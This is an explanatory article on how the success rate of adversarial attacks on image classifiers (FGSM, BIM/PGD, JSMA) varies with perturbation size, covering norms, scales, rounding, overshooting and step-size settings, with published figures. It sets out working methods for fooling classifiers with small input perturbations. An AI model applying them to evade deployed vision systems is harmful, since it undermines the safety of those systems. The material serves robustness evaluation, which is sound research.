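# How the success rate of adversarial attacks depends on perturbation size: FGSM, iterative attacks and JSMA

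## What a success curve measures and how to set one up

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return the name of what it shows. How often an attack works depends on how large a change the attacker may make. If no change is allowed, the model makes only its usual mistakes, and if any change is allowed, success is meaningless because the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. A success curve covers the limits between these extremes. It plots the largest change allowed on one axis and the share of attacked images on which the attack works on the other.

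Three attacks from the 2010s make good test cases because they distribute the allowed perturbation differently. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by the same amount. Iterative gradient attacks, such as the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), take many smaller steps. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few pixels, each by a large amount. Many papers report success rates for these attacks, but the rates are hard to compare because the papers differ in what they count as a success, which images they use, and which units they use for perturbation size.

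### The classifier and its attacker

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour one. It uses them to compute a score, called a logit, for each class. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one, and the classifier answers with the most probable class. The loss measures how wrong the answer is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

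An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x to raise the loss, hoping that the model gets x + δ wrong. The model's parameters, which training adjusts to lower the loss, stay fixed. To choose δ, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a changed image that the model misclassifies and whose distance from the original is at most some small number ε, the budget. The definition assumes that a change within the budget does not alter what the picture shows. This assumption is uncontroversial at small budgets but fails at large ones, where a "successful" attack may just have covered up the object.

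An attacker needs access to the model itself to compute gradients, and an attack with this access is called a white-box attack. Researchers disagree about how realistic such access is. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, call it clearly impractical in real-world cases. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider it both conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute and attack that instead. The dispute matters less for measuring a success curve, because the aim is to learn how small a change can fool the model, and gradients help a great deal in finding small changes.

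### Four ways to measure the size of a change

Image research measures the size of a perturbation with four norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 is the number of values that changed.

Measures of perturbation size can disagree about which of two perturbations is larger. Suppose two attackers alter a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel grey images with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One shifts the brightness of all 784 pixels by 8/255, which looks like a faint haze. The other turns 20 black pixels white.

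| Norm | Haze over all 784 pixels | 20 pixels from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 0.88 | 4.47 |
| ℓ1 | 24.6 | 20 |
| ℓ0 | 784 | 20 |

FGSM and its iterative descendants change every pixel slightly, which is a small perturbation under ℓ∞ but the largest possible under ℓ0. JSMA changes a few pixels by the full range, so its perturbation is small under ℓ0 but the largest possible under ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms perfectly captures how similar two images look to a person.

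Even ℓ0 needs a convention for colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changed. Under JSMA's convention, each changed colour value counts separately, so a single pixel can add up to 3 to the total.

### The ideal curve

Fix a norm and write d(x) for the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation of the image x: the least change, among all those that leave a valid image, that makes the model misclassify it. If the model already gets x wrong, d(x) is 0. The ideal success curve is then

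S*(ε) = the share of images with d(x) ≤ ε.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε instead of a number at one chosen ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the complement of the success rate, the share of images with d(x) > ε, which is the model's robust accuracy under a perfect attack.

S* never falls as the budget grows, because an image that counts as a success at one budget also counts as one at every larger budget. For example, an image with d(x) ≤ 2 also has d(x) ≤ 3.

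Nobody can compute d(x) exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so we use a real attack to estimate it. Let a(x) be the size of the successful perturbation that the attack finds for image x, or infinity if it finds none. Since d(x) is the smallest size that works, a(x) is at least d(x). Every image that the attack breaks within budget ε therefore also counts towards S*(ε), so the attack's curve lies on or below the ideal one at every budget. A low curve can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak, and the curve alone does not show which. Bounding S*(ε) from above requires a proof that some images have no adversarial example within ε.

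Unlike the ideal curve, a measured curve can also fall as the budget grows. FGSM always uses its whole budget in one step, and on some images a step of 4 causes a misclassification while a step of 8 overshoots to a point the model classifies correctly. Counting an image as broken at budget 8 if the attack broke it at any budget up to 8 keeps the curve from falling. This is legitimate because a budget of 8 also allows the smaller perturbations.

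### Ten images

To illustrate how such a curve behaves, suppose that the model classifies ten images correctly and that the smallest ℓ∞ perturbations that make it misclassify them are 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 20, in units of 1/255.

| Budget (ℓ∞, in units of 1/255) | Images broken | S* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 | 30% |
| 2 | 5 | 50% |
| 4 | 7 | 70% |
| 8 | 8 | 80% |
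| 9 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 10 | 100% |

The attack succeeds on half the images at a budget of 2. The other half need larger budgets, up to 20, and the curve stays at 90% from 9 until 20 because of a single image. Someone who measured only at 8, a common ℓ∞ budget for small colour images, would report 80% and couldn't tell whether the remaining two images needed a budget of 9 or 90.

On a second hypothetical model, every image has a smallest perturbation of exactly 5. At a budget of 2, the perfect attack breaks half the images on the first model and none on the second. At 8, it breaks 80% on the first and all of them on the second. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the budget.

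Rankings of real models also change with the budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) compared five classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, at each of three budgets. All three budgets were reasonable by the standards of the field, but they led to different rankings. Scionis and colleagues found the same instability in RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. When they moved the budget away from the benchmark's own, 17 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places under ℓ2.

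### Choices to fix before measuring

The choice of norm comes first, because d(x) is undefined without one. It should depend on what the attacker can plausibly do or on the claim being tested. If a model's makers claim it is robust to small ℓ2 changes, an attack that succeeds by adding a few bright dots doesn't disprove that claim, although the result is still worth knowing.

The pixel scale causes confusion because image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but networks rarely receive those numbers. Bu and colleagues list three conversions in common use: one divides by 255 and subtracts a half, another stretches the values to run from −1 to 1, and another subtracts the average image and leaves the scale alone. A change of 8 grey levels is 0.031 on the first scale, 0.063 on the second and 8 on the third. If an attack library is given a budget on the wrong scale, it will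 run without an error and return a curve stretched by a factor of 2 or 255. Every budget should therefore be stated with its norm and scale, as in "ℓ∞, 8/255".

The goal matters a great deal as well. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen class. For a given image the smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest over all possible targets, so the ideal targeted curve never lies above the ideal untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner measured the difference on MNIST with a search for small ℓ2 perturbations that succeeded every time. With the easiest target class for each image the mean size was 1.94, with a random target 3.47, and with the hardest target 6.03. The choice of target alone tripled the size of the change. A targeted success rate therefore needs a note on how the experimenter picked the targets. (In practice the theory can slip: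 Carlini and colleagues observe that trying every target in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run, because the two kinds of attack climb different functions.)

The success rate also depends on which images are counted. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) computes untargeted success only over images that the model originally classified correctly, but targeted success over all images. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attack software, always divides by all images, so its curves do not start at zero. A model with 80% clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, already shows 20% "success" at a budget of 0 because it misclassifies a fifth of the images without any attack. Both conventions are defensible. Counting only correctly classified images isolates what the attack adds, while counting all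 images gives the error rate that a user of the model would experience. Comparing results that use different conventions is misleading unless the difference is stated.

The last choice is which kind of attack to run. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) divides attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, try to cause an error while keeping the perturbation within a preset limit ε. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

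A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve from one run per image. Once the sizes it found are sorted, the success count at each ε is the number of sizes no larger than ε. A fixed-budget attack gives only one point per run. To find the smallest budget that works on each image, Dong and colleagues use a binary search, raising the budget after a failure and lowering it after a success. This search is reliable only if an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. For an attack that can overshoot, like FGSM, it may settle on the wrong threshold, and trying a fixed list of budgets from small to large is slower but safer. JSMA shares features of both types. It alters pixels until the class flips or it reaches a cap, so a run with a generous cap records a size for each image on which it succeeds.

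### From accuracy to success rate

Many papers report the model's accuracy under attack and no success rate at all. To convert one into the other, divide the accuracy under attack by the clean accuracy and subtract the result from one:

success on images first classified correctly = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy).

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, for example, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, an image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The basic iterative method, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale, reduced accuracy from 78.3% on clean images to 31.4%. The ratio of these accuracies is 0.40, so the attack succeeded on about 60% of the images that the model had first classified correctly. Dividing the number of misclassified images by the total instead gives a success rate of 100 − 31.4 = 68.6% for the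 same run.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an error. ImageNet results often use a "top-5" rule, which counts the model as right if the true class is among its five best guesses. Under that rule, accuracy in the same experiment fell from 94.1% to 43.1%, which converts to a success rate of 54%.

The conversion assumes that every image the model classifies correctly under attack was also classified correctly before it. If the attack instead corrected some of the model's mistakes, and these images made up 2% of the whole set, only 29.4 of the 31.4 points would be originally correct images that survived, and the true success rate would be 62.5%. The formula counts corrected mistakes as images that survived the attack, so it can only understate the success rate.

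The error is usually small, but Kurakin and colleagues found an exception when they trained a network on FGSM images and then tested it with FGSM. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and rose to between 86% and 89% under attack. For the smallest budget, the formula gives a success rate of about −13%. At least about a tenth of all the images must have gone from wrong to right. Kurakin and colleagues' explanation, which they call label leaking, is that FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable step, and the network had learned to recover the label from the perturbation.

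Someone with access to the individual images can avoid the problem by recording whether the model classified each one correctly before and after the attack. The formula is for readers who have only the published averages.

### Why the average size of successful changes misleads

Papers on minimum-norm attacks often report the mean perturbation size. A smaller mean indicates a better attack only if the attacks succeed on the same images.

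A perfect attack breaks all ten images with a mean perturbation size of 4.85. A weaker attack that finds the smallest perturbation for the six easiest images and fails on the other four has a mean of 1.58 over its successes. The weaker attack looks three times as good by this measure because the mean leaves out the four images that would have raised it.

Carlini and Wagner compared several formulas that an attacker might minimise in a targeted attack on MNIST. Two differed only in whether they compared the model's probabilities or its logits. Against the hardest target class, the mean ℓ2 size of the perturbations was 2.93 with probabilities and 6.03 with logits, but the version with probabilities succeeded on only 18% of the images, while the version with logits succeeded on all of them. They note in their table that the means cover only successful attacks, so a reader who compared the means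 alone would pick the wrong formula.

The median is safer, as long as failed attacks are counted as infinitely large perturbations. It is then the budget at which the attack reaches 50% success, so it is correctly infinite for an attack that works on 18% of images. The median is only one point on the curve, and Cinà and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the success rate at larger budgets.

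### Counting successes on real images

One of the ten images has a smallest perturbation of 0.5/255, or half a grey level. Ordinary image files can't store such a change because they hold only whole-number values. Attack software works with continuous numbers, so saving its result as a picture rounds each value, and the saved image differs slightly from the one that fooled the model.

Carlini and Wagner expected this rounding to weaken an attack only slightly. They corrected for it with a search that changes one pixel value at a time, which never failed in their tests, and they counted successes only on the final whole-number images. Few others did this. Bu and colleagues tested 20 published attack and verification tools, most of them on 100 ImageNet photographs or on MNIST digits, and counted each tool's successes before and after converting the images back to whole values. Fourteen tools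 lost successes, and eight of those lost more than half.

| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| L-BFGS attack | 100% | 77% |
| FGSM | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| JSMA | 96% | 96% |

The three attacks at the top of the table search for the smallest change that works, so they tend to stop just past the boundary between two classes. Rounding then shifts each value by up to half a grey level, which is enough to push the image back across it. BIM takes steps of whole grey levels, so rounding doesn't alter them, and JSMA makes changes so large that half a level has little effect. FGSM's tiny loss came from a budget of 0.3, which is 76.5 grey levels; when Bu and colleagues set it to 76/255, the loss disappeared.

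These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because Bu and colleagues ran the tools on different models and data, mostly with default settings. They acknowledge that comparisons between tools may be unfair. The 10% is also for a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack without the repair search, and adding the search improved the result greatly on MNIST. Still, *DMS* (2024) suggests that the problem persisted after the tools of 2019. On Inception v3, rounding to the nearest whole value left Carlini and Wagner's attack with about 24% success on each of two image sets, while PGD kept at least 96%.

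Whether an attack's successes survive rounding can depend on the software used to run it. Foolbox, a widely used attack library, by default followed BIM with a binary search between the original image and the adversarial one to find the closest point that still fooled the model. This search produces fractional pixel values, and switching it on raised the share of BIM's successes that rounding destroyed from none to 90%. Building a success curve by shrinking perturbations in this way carries the same risk, which is greatest at the small budgets where the curve is most interesting.

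To avoid this problem, Bu and colleagues recommend counting a success only if the whole-number image still fools the model. It makes sense to measure the perturbation's size on that image as well, since rounding changes the size too. Under ℓ∞ the curve can then rise only at whole grey levels, so a budget of 2.5/255 gives the same success rate as 2/255. The attack can no longer succeed on the first of the ten images at 0.5 grey levels. It may not succeed at 1 either, because the perturbation that worked at 0.5 may have no whole-number neighbour that works.

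## Running the one-step gradient-sign attack at increasing sizes

FGSM's formula includes the perturbation size ε, so measuring its success curve takes little more than running the attack at a range of ε values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the attack from the idea that neural networks behave almost linearly around an ordinary image. FGSM is close to the best possible attack under ℓ∞ when this idea holds, but when it doesn't, the success rate levels off as ε grows and can even fall.

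### Why the attack uses the sign of the gradient

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the image x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

with one term for each pixel value. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets each δᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever happens to the other pixels, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore

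δ = ε · sign(g),

and it raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, written ε‖g‖₁.

If three pixels have gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and the budget is 0.1, FGSM adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and raises the loss by 0.45. A step proportional to the gradient, with the same largest change, adds (0.1, −0.033, 0.017) and raises the loss by only 0.34, because it leaves most of the budget for the second and third pixels unused. But the sign step is the right choice only under ℓ∞. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, list the solutions for other norms. Under an ℓ2 budget, the solution is a step along the gradient itself, and under an ℓ1 budget, it is to put the whole change on the pixel with the largest gradient.

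A faint change can have a large effect because the contributions of all the pixels add up. If the entries of the gradient have average size c, FGSM raises the approximate loss by εcn, which grows with the number of pixels n although no pixel moves by more than ε. On a 784-pixel MNIST digit where every entry has the same size c, the rise is 784εc. If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical change is only √784 = 28 times εc, as likely to be a fall as a rise.

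Inkawhich (2018) shows the whole procedure in code in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch library. The program skips any image the model already misclassifies. For the rest, it computes the gradient of the loss, adds ε times the gradient's sign to the image, clips the result to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, and classifies the new image. The model expects standardised pixels (with the mean subtracted, then divided by the standard deviation), so the program converts the image back to the 0–1 scale before adding the perturbation and standardises it again afterwards.

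### The linear case, where the attack is exact

Consider a classifier with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, that computes a score w·x + b from weights w and answers with the sign of the score. Its margin on an image is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. The loss rises as the margin shrinks, so FGSM moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, and the new margin is

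m − ε‖w‖₁.

The attack succeeds once ε exceeds m/‖w‖₁. With weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a margin of 0.7, the threshold is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. No other perturbation can succeed at a smaller ε, because changing pixel i by at most ε lowers the margin by at most ε|wᵢ|, and FGSM achieves that maximum on every pixel. FGSM therefore has the highest possible success rate at every ε. Clipping pixels to the valid range raises the threshold on some images, but FGSM remains optimal because each pixel still moves as far as it can in the direction that lowers the margin.

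Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear classifier, a logistic regression model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under the attack with ε = 0.25.

When a linear model has more than two classes, the attacker can choose which wrong class to aim for. The best target is the class whose score can overtake the true class's score with the smallest change to the input. FGSM's gradient instead combines the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, so the attack is no longer exactly optimal. It still does very well in practice. Korotkova and Katrutsa attacked a logistic regression trained on all ten MNIST digits, which had a clean accuracy of 92.68%. Accuracy fell to 85.56% at ε = 0.01, 16.62% at 0.05 and 0.44% at 0.1. As a share of the images first classified correctly, these are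 success rates of 8%, 82% and 99.5%.

### Early results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the attack on several models with more than two classes, each at a single budget.

| Model | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
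| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The softmax classifier is linear apart from its last step, and a maxout network is built from linear pieces. An RBF network, by contrast, gives a class high confidence only near particular points in the space of images. The ordering fits the linear explanation, since the most linear model failed most often and the least linear one failed least often, with almost no confidence in its mistakes. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1%, so averaging gave little protection.

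These error rates count all images, including those misclassified before the attack. This makes little difference for the maxout network because its clean error rate was about 0.94%. The attack succeeded on 89.3% of the digits that network had classified correctly.

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 budgets can't be compared directly because they are on different scales. On MNIST's 0–1 scale, 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, a very visible change. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the range from black to white.

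The attack has to be run at several perturbation sizes to show how its success rate changes with size. Inkawhich's tutorial ran it at seven sizes on the 10,000 MNIST test digits, using a small convolutional network.

| ε (ℓ∞, pixels from 0 to 1) | Accuracy | Success on images first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 96.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.15 | 77.9% | 21.1% |
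| 0.2 | 55.8% | 43.5% |
| 0.25 | 32.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.3 | 16.5% | 83.2% |

The conversion to success rates is exact here because the program never attacks an image that the model already misclassifies. The success rate rises slowly at first, since few digits lie close to a wrong class, and fastest between 0.15 and 0.25. At 0.25 the attack succeeds on 67% of the attacked images, whereas it produced error rates of 89.4% on the maxout network and 99.9% on the softmax classifier. The success of FGSM on MNIST at 0.25 therefore depends heavily on the model.

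### The nearly flat curve on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM raised Inception v3's top-1 error rate to about 63% at ε = 2 on the 0–255 scale, and to only about 69% at ε = 32. They also reported that a normally trained network, after 90,000 training steps, had an accuracy of 76.8% on clean images, 40.7% at ε = 2, 39.0% at 4, 37.9% at 8 and 36.7% at 16. The corresponding success rates are 47%, 49%, 51% and 52%, so a perturbation of two grey levels was enough for almost all of the attack's successes.

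FGSM failed on about half of the images even at a much larger budget, but adversarial examples existed for nearly all of them. In the same paper, an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class left Inception v3 with 0.7% accuracy at ε = 16.

The flat curve means that the gradient at the original image is a useful guide for only a short distance. Most of the images that FGSM could get misclassified were already misclassified at small perturbation sizes, and moving the others further in the same direction did little. If the loss were linear out to 32 grey levels, each extra level would add as much to it as the first, and more images would be misclassified as the perturbation grew.

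More images may also change outcome than the average suggests. A six-point rise could mean that the attack newly succeeds on 6% of the images and loses none of its earlier successes, or that it newly succeeds on 20% while another 14% return to the correct class. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record of each image at each budget.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, extended the curve to much larger perturbations, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Even the smallest ε halved top-1 accuracy, which then stayed roughly level until ε = 32 and slowly declined to almost zero at 128. But changing every pixel by 128 grey levels makes the image unrecognisable to people too, so it no longer has a correct label, and misclassifying it is not much of a success for the attack. In their later experiments they kept ε at or below 16, where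 a person sees only slight noise, if any.

### Why a larger step can fail

FGSM overshoots when the region of wrong answers along its path is narrow enough for the full step to come out on the other side. Suppose that on some image the margin of the true class over its nearest rival, measured along FGSM's direction, is

1 − 3ε + 2ε².

This factors into (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε), so it is negative only when ε is between 0.5 and 1. The gradient at the original image gives only the first two terms, 1 − 3ε, which predict success at every ε above one third.

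| ε | Predicted margin, 1 − 3ε | Actual margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.28 | fails |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.12 | fails, although the prediction was success |
| 0.7 | −1.10 | −0.12 | works |
| 1.2 | −2.60 | 0.28 | fails again |

The linearly predicted margin keeps falling as ε increases, but the actual margin reaches its minimum at ε = 0.75 and then rises. Over a set of images, the success rate falls whenever a larger step moves more images out of wrong-class regions than into them.

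*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) reports such a fall. The researchers took 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly and attacked Inception v3 with budgets from 1 to 40 on the 0–255 scale. FGSM's success rate declined at large budgets, while iterative attacks soon reached 100%. At ε = 16, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of the images, and its success rate on three other normally trained networks was between 55.3% and 72.9%. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline largely to the assumption that the decision boundary (the surface separating one class from another) is linear, which is inappropriate for large perturbations.

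Their curve differs slightly from those Kurakin and colleagues measured on the same architecture, which stay level or rise slowly until 32. The images differ, and the trained copies of the network may too, so the exact size at which success starts to fall probably isn't a general fact about Inception v3. In both studies, a larger single step gains very little.

The success rate of a related one-step attack can also fall as ε grows. This attack moves every pixel by ε towards the class that the model considers least likely, rather than away from the true class. In Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, it left a normally trained network with 30.8% accuracy at ε = 2 and 27.2% at both 4 and 8, but 29.5% at 16. A deeper network showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 30.0% at 8 to 31.6% at 16.

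A large FGSM step doesn't always overshoot. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's ten class scores as they moved one image of a 4 along FGSM's direction. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the network's answers stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. They concluded that almost any sufficiently large step in the right direction works. However, their plot covers only one image and one network, and the later ImageNet curves show that the conclusion doesn't hold for every model.

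*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2020) introduces a direct measure of the problem, called distortion. The researchers take the images that a model classifies correctly both before the attack and after the full FGSM step, then test 100 points along the path between the two. Distortion is the share of these images that the model misclassifies at some intermediate point. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, distortion stayed at zero throughout training for networks trained on multi-step attacks. For a network trained on one-step examples, it became high just as the network lost its accuracy against PGD. The full step is a very poor test of such a network, because the model misclassifies many images at smaller steps that it classifies correctly at the full step.

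### Trying every size up to the budget

The remedy is to compute FGSM's direction once, try a series of sizes from small to large, and record the smallest one that works:

t(x) = the smallest ε at which x + ε · sign(g) fools the model.

The image with margin 1 − 3ε + 2ε² then counts as a success at every budget above 0.5, including 1.2. Kim and colleagues use the same rule to choose training examples, taking the smallest step that causes an error, or the full step if no smaller step does.

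Testing more sizes takes little extra computation, because the gradient is the same for every size and each additional size requires only one more classification. For images with whole grey levels and a maximum size of 32/255, testing all 32 sizes takes one gradient and 32 classifications of perturbed images. The Foolbox library builds this search into its version of FGSM, which raises the size until the model misclassifies the image. Its documentation page *Gradient-based attacks* shows a default of 1,000 sizes between 0 and 1 for a related attack that uses the gradient itself rather than its sign. That is about four sizes per grey level, which is finer than an ordinary image file can store.

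Two papers can both report results for "FGSM at 16/255" when one took a single step of 16/255 and the other tried every step size up to 16/255. Plotting the success rate for both is useful because the gap between the curves is the share of images on which a smaller step succeeded but the full step failed.

The search can't repair a bad direction. It tests points on one straight line, and t(x) may be far larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation, or infinite. A model with two pixels is enough to show why. Let the margin be

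1 − 2δ₁ − 0.1δ₂ + 3δ₁δ₂.

At the original image, raising either pixel lowers the margin, so FGSM raises both by ε. The margin is then 1 − 2.1ε + 3ε², which never drops below 0.63, so FGSM fails at every step size. But raising the first pixel by 0.35 and lowering the second by the same amount gives a margin of about −0.03, so an adversarial example exists within a budget of 0.35.

FGSM moves the second pixel in the wrong direction because that pixel's gradient is tiny at the start and soon changes sign. Once the first pixel has risen by 0.1, lowering the second reduces the margin. Recomputing the gradient at that point would give the right direction, which is why iterative attacks take many small steps.

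### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) compared FGSM's direction with that of a seven-step PGD attack on a Swin transformer, an image network, fine-tuned on adversarial examples. The two perturbations were very similar at ε of 4/255 and 8/255. As the budget grew, their directions diverged and FGSM raised the loss less and less relative to PGD. The paper used a separately tuned model for each budget, so some of the change may come from the models. Still, the pattern is consistent with the linear approximation becoming less accurate with distance, and it suggests that on a robustly trained model the approximation can stay accurate for several grey levels.

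Korotkova and Katrutsa tested FGSM on two normally trained CIFAR-10 models. ResNet-56, a convolutional network, had a clean accuracy of 94.37%, and a vision transformer had 97.28%.

| ε (ℓ∞) | ResNet-56 accuracy | ResNet-56 success | Transformer accuracy | Transformer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50.7% | 46% | 22.6% | 77% |
| 16/255 | 41.5% | 56% | 16.0% | 84% |
| 32/255 | 32.6% | 65% | 13.2% | 86% |
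| 64/255 | 20.9% | 78% | 12.7% | 87% |

The transformer was more accurate than ResNet-56 but easier to fool at every budget. Architecture may not be the only reason, because the transformer also takes a much larger version of each image. FGSM changed about 3,072 values per image on ResNet-56 and 150,528 on the transformer, 49 times as many. An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so having more values doesn't reduce how much the attack can change each one.

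The attack's success rate on the transformer has almost stopped rising by 32/255, where accuracy is not far above 10%. An attack that only scrambles the image can't be expected to push the success rate above about 90%, because random guessing among ten equally common classes is still right 10% of the time. Getting closer to 100% requires perturbations that reliably steer the model away from the true class.

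The same paper's tables also list PGD, but Korotkova and Katrutsa ran it under an ℓ1 budget and included FGSM under ℓ∞ only for reference. An ℓ1 budget of 64/255 allows a total change of 64 grey levels over the whole image, whereas the same ℓ∞ budget allows 64 for every value. PGD seems to do almost nothing in these tables, leaving the transformer at 97.28% even at 64/255, but with such different budgets this doesn't show that one step is more effective than many.

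*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) compares FGSM with a newer attack that concentrates its changes on the pixels that matter most to the model's answer. On small pictures of animal faces, with both attacks tuned to be barely noticeable, FGSM at ε = 0.2 fooled the model on 52% of images and the newer attack on 73%. Increasing the perturbation size further also raised FGSM's success rate by less than the newer attack's.

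## Running iterative attacks: step size and number of steps

An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it can change direction if the first gradient is misleading. The experimenter also has to choose the step size and the number of steps, and poor choices can make the success rate level off when it should keep rising as the perturbation size grows.

### The basic iterative method

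Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM) as FGSM applied many times. Write x for the original image, xₜ for the image after t steps, gₜ for the gradient of the loss at xₜ and α for the step size. The attack starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)).

The clip works on each pixel value separately. If a value is more than ε from the original, the clip moves it back to distance ε. It also keeps values in the valid range by setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 255 to 255.

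FGSM failed on the two-pixel model with margin 1 − 2δ₁ − 0.1δ₂ + 3δ₁δ₂, even though the model has an adversarial example within a budget of 0.35. BIM finds this example using steps of 0.05.

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.03 |

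The first step wrongly raises the second pixel, as FGSM does. At the new point, that pixel's gradient has the opposite sign, so the attack lowers the pixel from then on. The first pixel reaches its limit at step 7, and clipping holds it there while the second moves the rest of the way to its own limit.

On real networks the direction can change a great deal. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) compared one-step and multi-step perturbations on an ordinary Inception v3 in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They found an average cosine similarity of only 0.13, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. If both attacks moved every pixel by the full ε, this would mean they moved about 57% of the pixels in the same direction, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance.

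### The steps must cover the budget

Each step changes a pixel by at most α, so k steps change it by at most kα. An attack that starts from the original image can therefore reach the edge of the budget only if kα ≥ ε, or α ≥ ε/k, the condition Tramèr and colleagues give. When kα is smaller than ε, the attack's effective budget is kα, even if its results are plotted at ε.

Someone measuring a curve can easily break this condition by accident. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, runs BIM by default with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 10 steps, so the attack can move a pixel by at most 20/255. If someone raises ε to 32/255 without changing the other settings, that limit stays the same. The measured curve is then flat from 20/255 onwards, even if the model is not at all robust to larger perturbations. A fixed step size causes a different problem when ε is small. With α = 2/255 and ε = 1/255,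 each step is twice ε, so clipping leaves each pixel at one end of its allowed range or the other, and the attack can't reach the values in between.

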